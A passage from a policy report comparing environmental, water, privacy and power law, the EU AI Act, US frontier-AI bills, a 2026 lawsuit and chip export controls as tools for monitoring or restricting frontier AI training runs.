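| Environmental | Shows turbines and generators, but not their use | Months or years if enforced before construction | Can push a plant across a border | Pollution terms are common; safety terms fit better in a federal lease | Can stop a project at one site, but rarely the training |
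| Water | Poor, because dry-cooled sites use little | Usually short if the developer can change the cooling | More often changes the cooling than the location | Limits on volume and source | Very unlikely |
| Privacy | Can reveal data sources through an investigation | Weeks to about a year for some data or products | Rarely moves computing | Notices, objections and data filtering | Can stop the use of some data; deleting a frontier model is possible but unlikely |

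Power law offers the best way to collect information, since almost every large cluster on the grid needs a new connection. Public land offers the best chance to attach AI safety terms, because a company accepts them by contract. Relocation would help safety only if the new location had better oversight, which none of these laws ensures.

### Laws and export controls written for AI

Rules written for AI can apply to the model directly. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The law covers models that companies offer in the EU, so a company that uses a model only internally and outside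 the EU may avoid it.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These measures give regulators much better information than an air permit does, but they generally don't let an official block a training run before it starts.

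In November 2026, online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further AI development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit targets the companies' AI work itself, so the groups do not need to find a defective permit.

Export controls apply earlier, when chips are sold. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has repeatedly changed the limits. These controls are stronger than a rule about one building because they can keep a whole country from buying the chips it would train on. But they do not limit training in the United States, and companies that cannot buy the chips may be able to rent them in another country.

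Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide system of chip tracking and built-in limits that would go further, though they acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready. Regulators would also have to keep lowering the threshold as better methods let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computing.

Power records could help enforce such a rule sooner. Suppose a developer reported a single run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days at a site with one gigawatt of total power. At the rates used earlier, the run would use less than 3 percent of the site's capacity, and a regulator could ask what the other chips were used for.
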